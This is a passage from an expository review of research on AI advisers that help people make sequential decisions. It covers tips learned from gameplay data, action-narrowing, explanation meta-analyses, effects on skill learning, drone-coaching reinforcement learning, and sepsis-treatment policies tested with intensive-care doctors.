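The approximation assumes that the tip has little effect on which states people reach. That would be wrong for the rescuer in the earlier example, who goes alone once, then calls too late and finishes with 20 fewer points. The formula would give the tip to go alone a gain of 10 points, because she never had three hours left in the recorded games.

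The researchers say they did not observe large shifts of this kind. Yet they attribute the failure of a rival tip partly to tips taking people into unfamiliar states.

### The kitchen game

Players managed a virtual kitchen that had to complete four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers differed in speed:

| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
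| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learned these times only by assigning tasks. The hard part was deciding when to give a worker an unsuitable task and when to leave them idle. In the normal version, players had all the workers for three rounds. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and players continued for four more with the other two workers. The best possible times were 20 steps with the chef and 34 without.

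The researchers first recorded 183 people playing the normal version and 172 playing the harder one, all without tips. From these records they produced three tips for each version. One came from their formula. Another was the one experienced players most often chose for future players from a list. The third came from a simpler program that picked out actions frequent in optimal play, regardless of how much they mattered.

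| Source of the tip | With the chef | Without the chef |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Experienced players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Frequency of actions | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the main experiment, 1,317 new people played the normal version and 1,011 the harder one. Each person received one of the three tips or none, at random. People given the formula's tip finished the last round in an average of 22.5 steps in the normal version and 37.1 in the harder one, significantly fewer than every other group. In the normal version, 35% of them played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

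The difference was much larger without the chef, where 19% of people with the formula's tip played optimally, compared with under 1% in each of the other groups. People without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that people with the formula's tip reached in one. The frequency-based tip was part of the optimal policy, but it made people slower than no tip. Correct advice can evidently slow people down if they don't know what else to change.

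### Why people followed the worse tip

More people followed the experienced players' tip than the formula's, especially in the harder version. This is understandable, since the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and people had just learned never to let the server cook. But if the sous-chef cooked all four burgers, the cooking alone would take 32 of the 34 steps. The players' tip pointed in the right direction but didn't go far enough, so anyone who followed it exactly could not play optimally.

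Adherence is also a misleading measure here. Many people in the group without tips had the server cook once anyway, so much of the apparent adherence to the players' tip would have happened without it. Apparent adherence to Li and colleagues' randomly timed advice was inflated in the same way.

Adherence to the formula's tip more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. People who received it also increasingly took other actions from the optimal policy that no tip mentioned, such as having the server chop once. The researchers conclude that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of this may have a simpler explanation, since following the tip determines part of the remaining schedule. If the server is busy cooking two burgers, the sous-chef has to take over other work.

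In a follow-up with 1,496 people, the researchers tried to increase adherence to the formula's tip directly. Paying people to follow it in the first two rounds after the chef left raised adherence in the last round by 18%, but saved only 0.4 steps, which is significant only in a one-sided test. Paying people and telling them that high-performing players followed the tip raised adherence by 13%, with almost no effect on speed. People who already understood how to use the tip seem to have been following it without being paid.

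The study does not measure how much performance is lost by giving people one simple rule instead of more detailed advice. No group received the complete optimal schedule or a recommendation at every step, either of which might have helped more people reach 34 steps. The tip also never came with a reason. "Server should cook twice, because cooking holds everything else up" might have persuaded people in the first round instead of the fourth.

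### Removing the bad options

An adviser can also make good decisions easier without giving the user anything to understand. In Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, a program removes the options that look poor and leaves the user to choose among the rest. It first rescales the expert policy's action values so that the best action has a value of 1 and the worst 0. The user may then choose any action in the set

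$$C(s) = \{a : \tilde q(s,a) + W \ge \tilde q(s,a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon\}$$

where q̃ is the rescaled value, and ε sets how far below the best an action may fall. At ε = 1, every action is available, and at ε = 0 there is usually only one. W is a small random boost that makes the sets change smoothly as ε changes.

If three actions are worth 40, 39 and 0 points, their rescaled values are 1, 0.975 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the user can choose either of the first two. The rule suits tasks with many options better than the bomb game. With two actions, the rescaled values are 1 and 0 however small the real difference, so at ε = 0.1 the adviser would make every decision itself unless the two actions tie.

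The designer finds the best ε by trying different values on users. The program starts with wide ranges of ε and tests the middle of each. It drops ranges whose results fall well below the best, then halves the rest and repeats. This works because a small change in ε can change the average reward only by a limited amount, as Straitouri and colleagues prove.

In a test of the method, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. A forest covered a grid of 100 squares, and at every step the player put out the fire on one square while the other fires could spread. The adviser faded the squares that players could not choose. The reward was minus the number of squares that caught fire.

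With the best setting, an ε of about 0.1, the reward was 29.65% better than when people played with every option available, which means the fire took about 30% fewer squares. The reward was also 2.31% better than when the expert policy played alone (p = 0.01), even though that policy was far better than unaided people. This is complementarity, which the tips study didn't test for. The 2.31% margin may be exaggerated, because the researchers used the same games to select the best setting and estimate its advantage, and the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. A new group playing only at that setting would give a fairer estimate.

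The method achieves complementarity without requiring users to know when to trust the adviser. Action sets prevent users from rejecting good advice for an option the policy rates as terrible. Users still have a choice when the policy rates several options as nearly equal, which is probably when its ranking is least reliable.

### What the user gives up

When the adviser fades a square, the user can't choose it, whereas she could ignore a tip. If the policy's state omits the collapsed stairwell, the adviser may remove the only safe route, and the rescuer can't take it even if she knows the building. The sociable rescuer may be unable to call her teammates because the designers left her liking for company out of the reward.

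The values behind the rule also assume that the user will play like an expert afterwards. In the earlier example with actions A and B, a strict action set would remove the safe action B and leave the user with A, although she usually gets the step after A wrong. Removing A would be better, but to do that the adviser would have to rank the actions by what this user is likely to do next. Testing ε on users protects them from this only on average, because the same ε applies in every state.

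Users lose information too. They can see from a faded square that the policy rates it poorly, but not why, and they may not notice if the policy is wrong about the situation. Straitouri and colleagues did not report whether players understood the game better or worse, or whether they felt restricted. They say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness. A button that restores the missing options would let users choose freely again, but they would then have to judge when to press it, which action sets were meant to make unnecessary.

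### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

If users keep all their options, they have to recognise bad advice themselves. The newest meta-analyses suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small, although designers often hope they will help users spot such advice. These analyses mostly cover single decisions, not sequences of decisions like those in the bomb game.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the predictions alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A difference of 0.09 would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of people who received only predictions.

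Even this may be too optimistic, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Haag measured accuracy, which can improve while overreliance gets worse. Suppose an adviser is right in 80% of two-way decisions, and an explanation makes people five percentage points less likely to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accepting more good advice prevents errors in 4% of decisions, while accepting more bad advice causes errors in 1%. Accuracy rises by three percentage points, although people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations whether or not they were correct.

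Complementarity is a harder test. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that explanations made no difference on average. They separated the experiments in which people learned the right answer after each case from those in which they didn't. The figures below compare the team with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, in standard deviations:

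| Experiments with explanations | Team compared with the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback on the right answer | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the right answer | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since a user who never finds out which advice was wrong cannot learn which reasons were bad. But only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of those assigned it at random. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the true effect behind the positive estimate could easily be zero. The negative figure also doesn't show that explanations did harm, because it compares teams with the better partner working alone, not with teams that had no explanations.

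Neither meta-analysis measures overreliance directly, so the evidence on it comes from individual experiments, which conflict. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when it was right, even though people found them harder to understand. Feature-importance explanations did not improve accuracy. But Cau and Spano also describe earlier experiments in which feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance, and one in which example-based explanations did so most when the AI was confident and wrong.

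Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini's *Calibrating Reliance* found that ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice in simulations with over 300 medical professionals, so overreliance isn't always the larger problem. The tasks may affect reliance as much as the explanations do, and the review *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026) argues that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions.

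The results may conflict partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. In maze experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. A feature-importance score for a loan applicant does not make checking the advice that easy, because the user still has to work out whether the score is reasonable.

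The explanation "Time was the most important factor" is hard for a rescuer to check, but "Take the stairs, because the bomb is one floor up and you have four hours left" gives her facts to compare with what she sees. If the stairwell has collapsed, she can tell that the advice doesn't account for it.

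## Better decisions now or lasting skill

If the bomb adviser tells the rescuer what to do whenever she is about to make a mistake, her score will be excellent, but it will give little indication of how she would do alone. To prepare her for a day when it fails, the adviser may have to let her work out some decisions herself and get a few of them wrong.

### Two objectives

If the adviser helps with the first *n* decisions and the user makes the next *m* alone, the two objectives are

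$$J_{\text{now}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{later}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the adviser's rule for choosing what help to give, and r_t is the user's reward at decision *t*. The adviser gives no help after decision *n*, so π affects the second sum mainly through what the user has learned.

In an invented example, the adviser can either recommend an action or give only the reason for it:

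| Help during the first *n* decisions | Right with help | Right later, alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended action | 90% | 50% |
| Reason only | 75% | 65% |

An adviser trained on the first objective would recommend actions, and one trained on the second would give reasons. If all decisions count equally, recommending gains 0.15*n* correct decisions and giving reasons gains 0.15*m*, so giving reasons is better only if the user will make more decisions alone than with help. If the adviser will always be available, *m* is zero and giving reasons gains nothing by this measure.

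### Does help reduce what people learn?

Better decisions now and lasting skill seem to conflict when the help consists of ready answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen people GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. In a similar reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group skipped more questions (8% compared with 1%). Pay did not depend on correct answers in the fraction experiments, so those results may partly reflect how hard people try when nothing is at stake.

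In the larger fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. It reports that unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm, according to Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

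In these trials, people learned less than they would have by practising alone. The evidence that people lose skills they already had is weaker. Trattner cites an observational study in which doctors working without AI detected adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. He also cites an experiment on dynamic decisions that detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit once the help ended.

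The bomb adviser probably poses less risk to users' skills than a chatbot that answers every question, because it intervened in only 9.5% of rounds and left users plenty of practice at deciding for themselves.

### Learning which kind of help to give

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained advisers for both objectives on the same data. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is 31, inactive and obese, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates and tai chi suit him better than running and rope skipping.

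The adviser could help in four ways:

- It could give no help.
- It could give only a reason, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals".
- It could give a recommendation with the reason.
- It could offer a button that revealed both.

A simulated AI system supplied the recommendations, about a quarter of which were wrong. With each wrong recommendation, it gave a reason that was true but unhelpful, for instance that running would let Daniel exercise as hard as he could. Reinforcement learning determined only which of the four kinds of help to give.

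One part of the state was the user's need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who score highly are more likely to study the reasons they are given. The other parts were the concept that decided the question (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition), whether the AI system was right, the user's record on that concept, and their score on three opening questions. The concept had four possible values and each of the other parts had two, which made 64 states.

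The reward combined the two objectives:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

Here *p* is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 produced an accuracy adviser, and setting it to 1 produced a learning adviser.

The program was trained offline, on a fixed set of records, instead of experimenting on users as it learned. The researchers collected the records by giving 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help, then ran Q-learning over the results 200 times. The discount factor was 0.99 for the learning adviser and 0 for the accuracy adviser, which therefore considered only the current question.

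The records contained much less information about learning than about accuracy. Participants made 3,408 decisions in the phases where help was possible but answered only 852 test questions afterwards. The program had to compare 256 combinations of state and help.

The resulting policies were easy to interpret. The accuracy adviser mostly gave recommendations when the AI system was right and often withheld them when it was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, the learning adviser favoured giving only the reason. It sometimes offered the button too, but in the training data these people pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition.

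Buçinca and colleagues then tested the advisers on new people:

| Comparison | Test with 316 people | Test with 964 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy adviser gave better decisions than constant recommendations with reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy adviser gave better decisions than the learning adviser | Only for high need for cognition | Yes |
| Learning adviser gave better unaided scores than the accuracy adviser | Only for low need for cognition | No |
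| Learning adviser gave better unaided scores than constant recommendations with reasons | No | No |

The one success in improving learning was modest. In the first test, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning adviser than from the accuracy adviser, but no more than from an ordinary system that always gave a recommendation and a reason. The accuracy adviser may have taught them unusually little because it often gave no help.

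The researchers suggest several reasons why learning was harder to improve. The second test had 15 questions with possible help instead of 21, to make room for more test questions, so people had fewer chances to learn. The explanations gave facts about exercises, but the task also required trade-offs, such as weighing someone's goals against their preferences. None of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. People with a high need for cognition may have learned under any adviser because they were already motivated to study the information. The first result (p = .02) may also have been due to chance, since the second test had more people and more test questions per person.

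The gains in accuracy were consistent, but they depended on a state that included whether the AI system was right, which a real adviser wouldn't know. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. That information probably helped some users outperform the AI system alone. In the second test, for example, people with a low need for cognition scored 77%, compared with 73% for the AI system. Similarly, in Noti and Chen's study of selective advice, the only group to beat the algorithm had an adviser that knew the right answers.

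### A coach that hands back control

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a drone-racing coach whose stated aim is later unaided performance. It acts through the controls more than through explanation. As the learner steers a simulated drone through a series of gates, the coach blends her command, a^L, with the command of an expert policy, π*:

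$$a = h \odot \pi^{*}(o) + (1-h) \odot a^{L}$$

Here *o* is what the coach observes, and *h* is the share of control it takes, from 0 (the learner flies alone) to 1 (the expert policy flies alone). Each direction of steering has its own *h*, so ⊙ denotes multiplication direction by direction.

The researchers describe coaching as a game between two players with different rewards. The learner wants a good lap, with or without help. The coach's reward is the "value of independence", the total the learner could expect to earn if all help stopped now:

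$$R_{\text{coach}}(s,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{skill } \theta,\ \text{no help from now on}\right]$$

This is a discounted version of the second objective above. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and is hidden from the coach, which estimates it from how quickly she passes each gate.

Calculating this reward would mean simulating at every step how the learner would go on to perform alone, so the researchers rewarded the coach for the change in skill instead. They prove that if one coach makes improvement at least as likely as another does at every skill level, it also does at least as well on the value of independence. They assume that skill never falls during an episode and that more skilled learners do no worse alone than less skilled ones.

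Training also requires simulated learners whose skill changes. In the model, skill rises with probability α_S after a success and α_F after a failure, and can also fall after a success. Leaving out the falls, a learner who succeeds with probability *p* improves with probability

$$p\,\alpha_S + (1-p)\,\alpha_F$$

The researchers assume that novices gain most from success and that learners get more out of failure as their skill grows. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of improving after a success (α_S = 0.3) and a 10% chance after a failure (α_F = 0.1). Help that raises her chance of success from 20% to 80% raises her overall chance of improving from 14% to 26%. For a skilled learner with α_S and α_F swapped, help that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% lowers the chance of improving from 20% to 12%. The coach should therefore help the novice and let the skilled learner fail more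 often.

The researchers assumed these trends about teaching rather than measuring them in pilots, although they varied the rates during training so that the coach would suit many kinds of learner. The model also updates skill based on success or failure, without directly accounting for how much of the flying the coach did. A gate passed mostly by the expert policy could therefore improve a simulated learner's skill as much as one the learner passed alone.

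Thirty-three people, mostly beginners, flew two laps alone, trained for 15 laps (about 40 minutes), and then flew two more laps alone. Each had one of three coaches:

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to improve skill | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Reduced help by a fixed rule | −11.3% | −2.00 |
| Made the smallest corrections needed for safety and task completion | −6.2% | −1.11 |

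Only the first group improved significantly on both measures. But the differences between the coaches were not significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), which is unsurprising with 11 people per group. The study also had no group that practised without a coach, so some of the 27.9% improvement may have come from flying 15 laps.

All three coaches gave the same kinds of spoken and visual cues, so the study doesn't test explanations. But its way of estimating skill would carry over to an adviser. After every three coached laps, the learner flew one alone so that the coach could update its estimate of her skill. The bomb adviser could likewise stay silent for a few rounds to find out what the user does without advice.

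### When to give only the reason

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what happens when an adviser withholds the answer. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Some questions came with a recommendation and a reason ("Avocados are a significant source of fat"). This improved their immediate decisions, but they learned no more from it than from hearing afterwards whether they had been right. When they got the reason alone, they decided better and learned more, and a second experiment confirmed this. Having people answer before they saw the recommendation and reason improved their final decisions but not their learning.

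The simulated adviser in those experiments was never wrong. In the larger test by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition also learned more from reasons alone than from reasons with recommendations, but with reasons alone they followed the AI system more often when it was wrong. Withholding the recommendation evidently doesn't protect users from a bad policy, perhaps because they work through a misleading reason and find it convincing.

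Giving only the reason, without the recommended action, makes most sense in training, where mistakes do little harm and the designers have checked the policy. In the bomb game, "Your teammates need three extra hours" leaves the rescuer to work out how the delay would affect her, and a wrong choice loses only 10 points. In a burning building, the adviser should recommend the action too. A player who thinks only about the current bomb may also need to be told more than the travel time, because she won't connect it with the bombs she will miss.

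Users can still learn from a recommendation if its explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this on 628 people, who chose among seven exercises. A model of the average person predicted a likely wrong choice, and the explanation compared that choice with the recommended exercise, including any ways in which the wrong choice was better.

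| Help during practice | Unaided score afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation, compared with the predicted choice | 47% |
| Recommendation, compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary reason | 39% |
| None | 32% |

The predicted comparison was significantly better than the ordinary reason, and people's decisions during practice were no less accurate. This is encouraging evidence for Li and colleagues' adviser, which uses a similar idea. But the predicted comparison was only marginally better than the random one, so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. The researchers suggest that a model of each individual might do better, but they did not test this.

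Another possibility is to let the user try first. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles, some with a button that revealed one piece of the answer for a small deduction. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help gained more skill. After accounting for that share, the researchers found no clear effect of the number of requests. Users chose when to ask, so the result doesn't prove that making them wait would help. A help button could also leave people with a low need for cognition almost without help, since they rarely press it.

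### Measuring what remains

People's scores with help are a poor guide to their scores without it. Wu and colleagues used scores from while help was available to predict people's final scores without help. Their predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who had not.

Testing people without help immediately afterwards is better, but it doesn't measure whether they will remember anything a week later. The experiments by Liu, Wu, Gajos, Buçinca, Wang and their colleagues all ended with that immediate test. Li and colleagues measured lasting effects while their adviser was still running, and the players in the kitchen game who learned more than their tip contained did so within a few rounds.

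Trattner proposes a stricter test of whether people learn from using AI to check facts, and the test would also work for other kinds of AI advice. Participants who used the AI return after, for example, 7 to 14 days and solve new problems without it. Researchers compare their scores with those of people who spent the same time practising without AI and people who did something unrelated. In his hypothetical example, people score 70% after AI help, 70% after unaided practice and 60% after the unrelated activity, which would mean that the AI help taught them something but no more than practice did.

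He distinguishes this from the immediate difference between working with and without the tool. If scores fall by 20 points when the tool is switched off, users may have lost skill, or the tool may simply have been improving their scores while they used it.

Players could play the bomb game again a week later without pop-ups and with their teammates closer, so that calling them is more often the right choice. Players who had learned to weigh the travel time would adapt and do better than those who had only memorised "go alone".

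## Studies with clinicians, teams and patients

The designers of the bomb game wrote its rules, so their program could practise as often as needed and they could check its advice. In a hospital, a program can't practise on patients, and experienced doctors often disagree about the right treatment. Researchers have tried parts of the method in settings more like this, but seldom all together. The studies with doctors tested advice and explanations but didn't model the individual doctor. Most of the studies with teams modelled the players but gave them little or no explanation.

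### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Intensive care doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They must repeatedly decide how much of each to give, and the result may not be clear for days, so the problem suits reinforcement learning. The best-known attempt to apply it is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

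In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, the program assigns a patient to one of 750 states, which are clusters of similar vital signs and laboratory results. Its 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The program receives a reward if the patient survives and a penalty if the patient dies. It estimates from the records how patients move between states after each treatment, then computes the policy with the highest expected reward.

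Testing whether this policy is better than the doctors is much harder than testing a forecast, because the records show only how patients did on the treatment they received, and the policy might have chosen a different one. A forecast can be compared with what happened next. For example, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a model that predicted patients' fluid needs on their second day in intensive care with 77.8% accuracy.

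Researchers get around this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from decisions that someone else made. The AI Clinician's evaluation used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

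Here G_i is the reward for patient *i*, and π_doc is how often doctors chose that action in that state. On a scale from −100 to 100, the rebuilt policy scored 83.8, compared with 80 to 90 for the original. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

These estimates may depend on very few patients. If the policy picks one action at each decision and doctors choose the same one 40% of the time, only about 1% of patients (186 of the 18,143) will have had the policy's treatment throughout the first five decisions, or 20 hours. After 40 hours, only two will have. All other patients have a weight of zero. The remaining patients may also be unusual, perhaps because they needed little treatment and would have survived anyway.

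The second problem is confounding, which more records would not solve. Doctors tend to give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. If the records don't fully capture how sick those patients were, high doses will look more harmful than they are. *Medical world models* (2026) lists doctors' behaviour, hospitals' habits and the selection of patients for treatment as sources of this bias. Critics of the AI Clinician have also objected that its recommendations often differ from what bedside doctors believe is right. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that biased evaluation may be the cause.

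The dispute also applies to newer policies. *DeepEN* (2025), which recommends how to feed intensive-care patients, uses a "doubly robust" estimate that combines reweighting with a model of outcomes. The estimate is accurate if either part is right, but a fact missing from the records can make both wrong. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests whether patients did worse when their doctors departed from the policy. But doctors may depart from it most often with the patients who are hardest to treat, and a regression can adjust only for recorded difficulties. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often its policy agrees with doctors. High agreement is some reassurance about safety, but a policy can improve on doctors' decisions only where it disagrees with them.

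A prospective trial, which follows new patients treated with and without the advice, would be far better evidence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) mentioned in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. No results on patients' outcomes seem to have followed, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, still calls for prospective evaluation before such policies go into use.

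### What intensive-care doctors did with the advice

A good policy helps patients only if doctors use it well. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the records. The researchers chose moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluids and vasopressor. They saw no advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, and a written recommendation with a chart of important features for the third. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five treatments and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

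Clinicians made the same choice as the AI Clinician in about 42% of cases (ten of 24) in each condition with advice, compared with eight of 24 without advice. The explanations made no visible difference to these choices, but they did make clinicians feel better about the advice. Adding the feature chart raised the advice's effect on their confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale. But the conditions always came in the same order, so some of this increase could come from growing familiarity with the system.

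Another problem was that the feature chart showed why the program had put the patient in a particular state, but not why that state called for a particular treatment. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

Agreement rates don't show how the clinicians used the advice. Seven ignored it throughout, three either accepted or rejected it whole, and two always accepted some part of it. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or by giving the fluid first and waiting to see whether the patient responded. The policy's value for its recommendation does not apply to these choices, because vasopressor with extra fluid is a different one of the 25 actions, and a patient given fluid first may be in a different state two hours later. An adviser for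 such users should be able to evaluate the combination a doctor proposes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence doesn't cover negotiation, because it assumes that users either take each recommendation or do what they usually do.

Eleven clinicians wanted information that the policy did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. As with the collapsed stairwell, this missing information is a good reason to leave the decision with the doctor. Other objections resulted from the policy's design. The program had divided fluid doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of records. Because most records involved little fluid, one recommended level was only 75 ml over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

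Nagendran and colleagues measured the effect on doses more precisely in a study of 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients under four conditions: no extra information, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's doses, and those doses with a feature-importance explanation. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patients with and without the extra information.

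| What doctors saw | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = .87) | 0.04 (p = .20) |
| AI doses | 90 (p = .002) | 0.05 (p = .01) |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 (p = .007) | 0.05 (p = .002) |

The AI doses clearly influenced prescriptions, and the explanation added nothing. The shifts are absolute values, so they probably include some ordinary variation between doctors. That would explain why a shift of 70 ml was far from statistically significant.

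Doctors spent about 83 seconds per patient both with an explanation and without any advice, so they may not have studied the explanations closely. Some said the features named in the explanations made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did, so asking doctors whether an explanation helps is a poor way to measure whether it influences them.

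Both studies tested feature importance, which is a weak form of explanation for clinicians. Eight of the clinicians in the think-aloud study expected the advice to follow treatment guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. A chart of important features doesn't address the objection that the advice departs from this order. Tailoring the explanation to the doctor would mean explaining why this patient should have vasopressors first, but neither system had a user model that could identify the objection.

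### When the advice is wrong

Those two studies could measure influence on dosing decisions but not whether the decisions improved, because nobody knew the right dose. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had five sepsis experts score every possible treatment beforehand. The AI system ranked treatments by predicted risk of death. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then tested it on those complex cases with 228 US critical-care doctors.

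Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave each doctor one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Doctors who got a single recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, significantly more than the 42.9% for one of the less prescriptive forms. Doctors without advice chose it in 47.1% of decisions, and following every recommendation would have meant choosing it in 31.8%. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive forms to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more room to reason.

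On these figures, the doctors and the system achieved complementarity. The system was better in ordinary cases, but here its recommendations were wrong about two-thirds of the time, which made complementarity easier to achieve.

The researchers think that weak advice helped because it made doctors reconsider their first assessment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) points out that theories of AI-assisted decisions focus on how far people should rely on advice. Such theories would not account for this benefit, and a low adherence rate would not reveal it either. If a message can help just by making someone think again, this could also explain part of the benefit of Li and colleagues' well-timed messages in the bomb game.

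Doctors don't always improve on the advice they are given. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed for patients in a physical simulation and then saw AI advice, some of it deliberately unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so an adviser could not use an unusual first dose to identify who is at risk of overreliance. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a realistic simulation of this kind, in which doctors examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse who asked for the prescription.

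Emergencies leave even less time to weigh advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 doctors and other clinicians watch 12 short videos based on real cases of injured children. For each child, the clinicians had to decide about a blood transfusion and neurosurgery within 30 seconds of the video's end. Some videos came with a display that collected the key facts as they emerged, and others came with the same display plus recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

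The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with a display of facts and recommendations as with no display (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). A display of facts alone made no significant difference, but the two displays did not differ significantly from each other.

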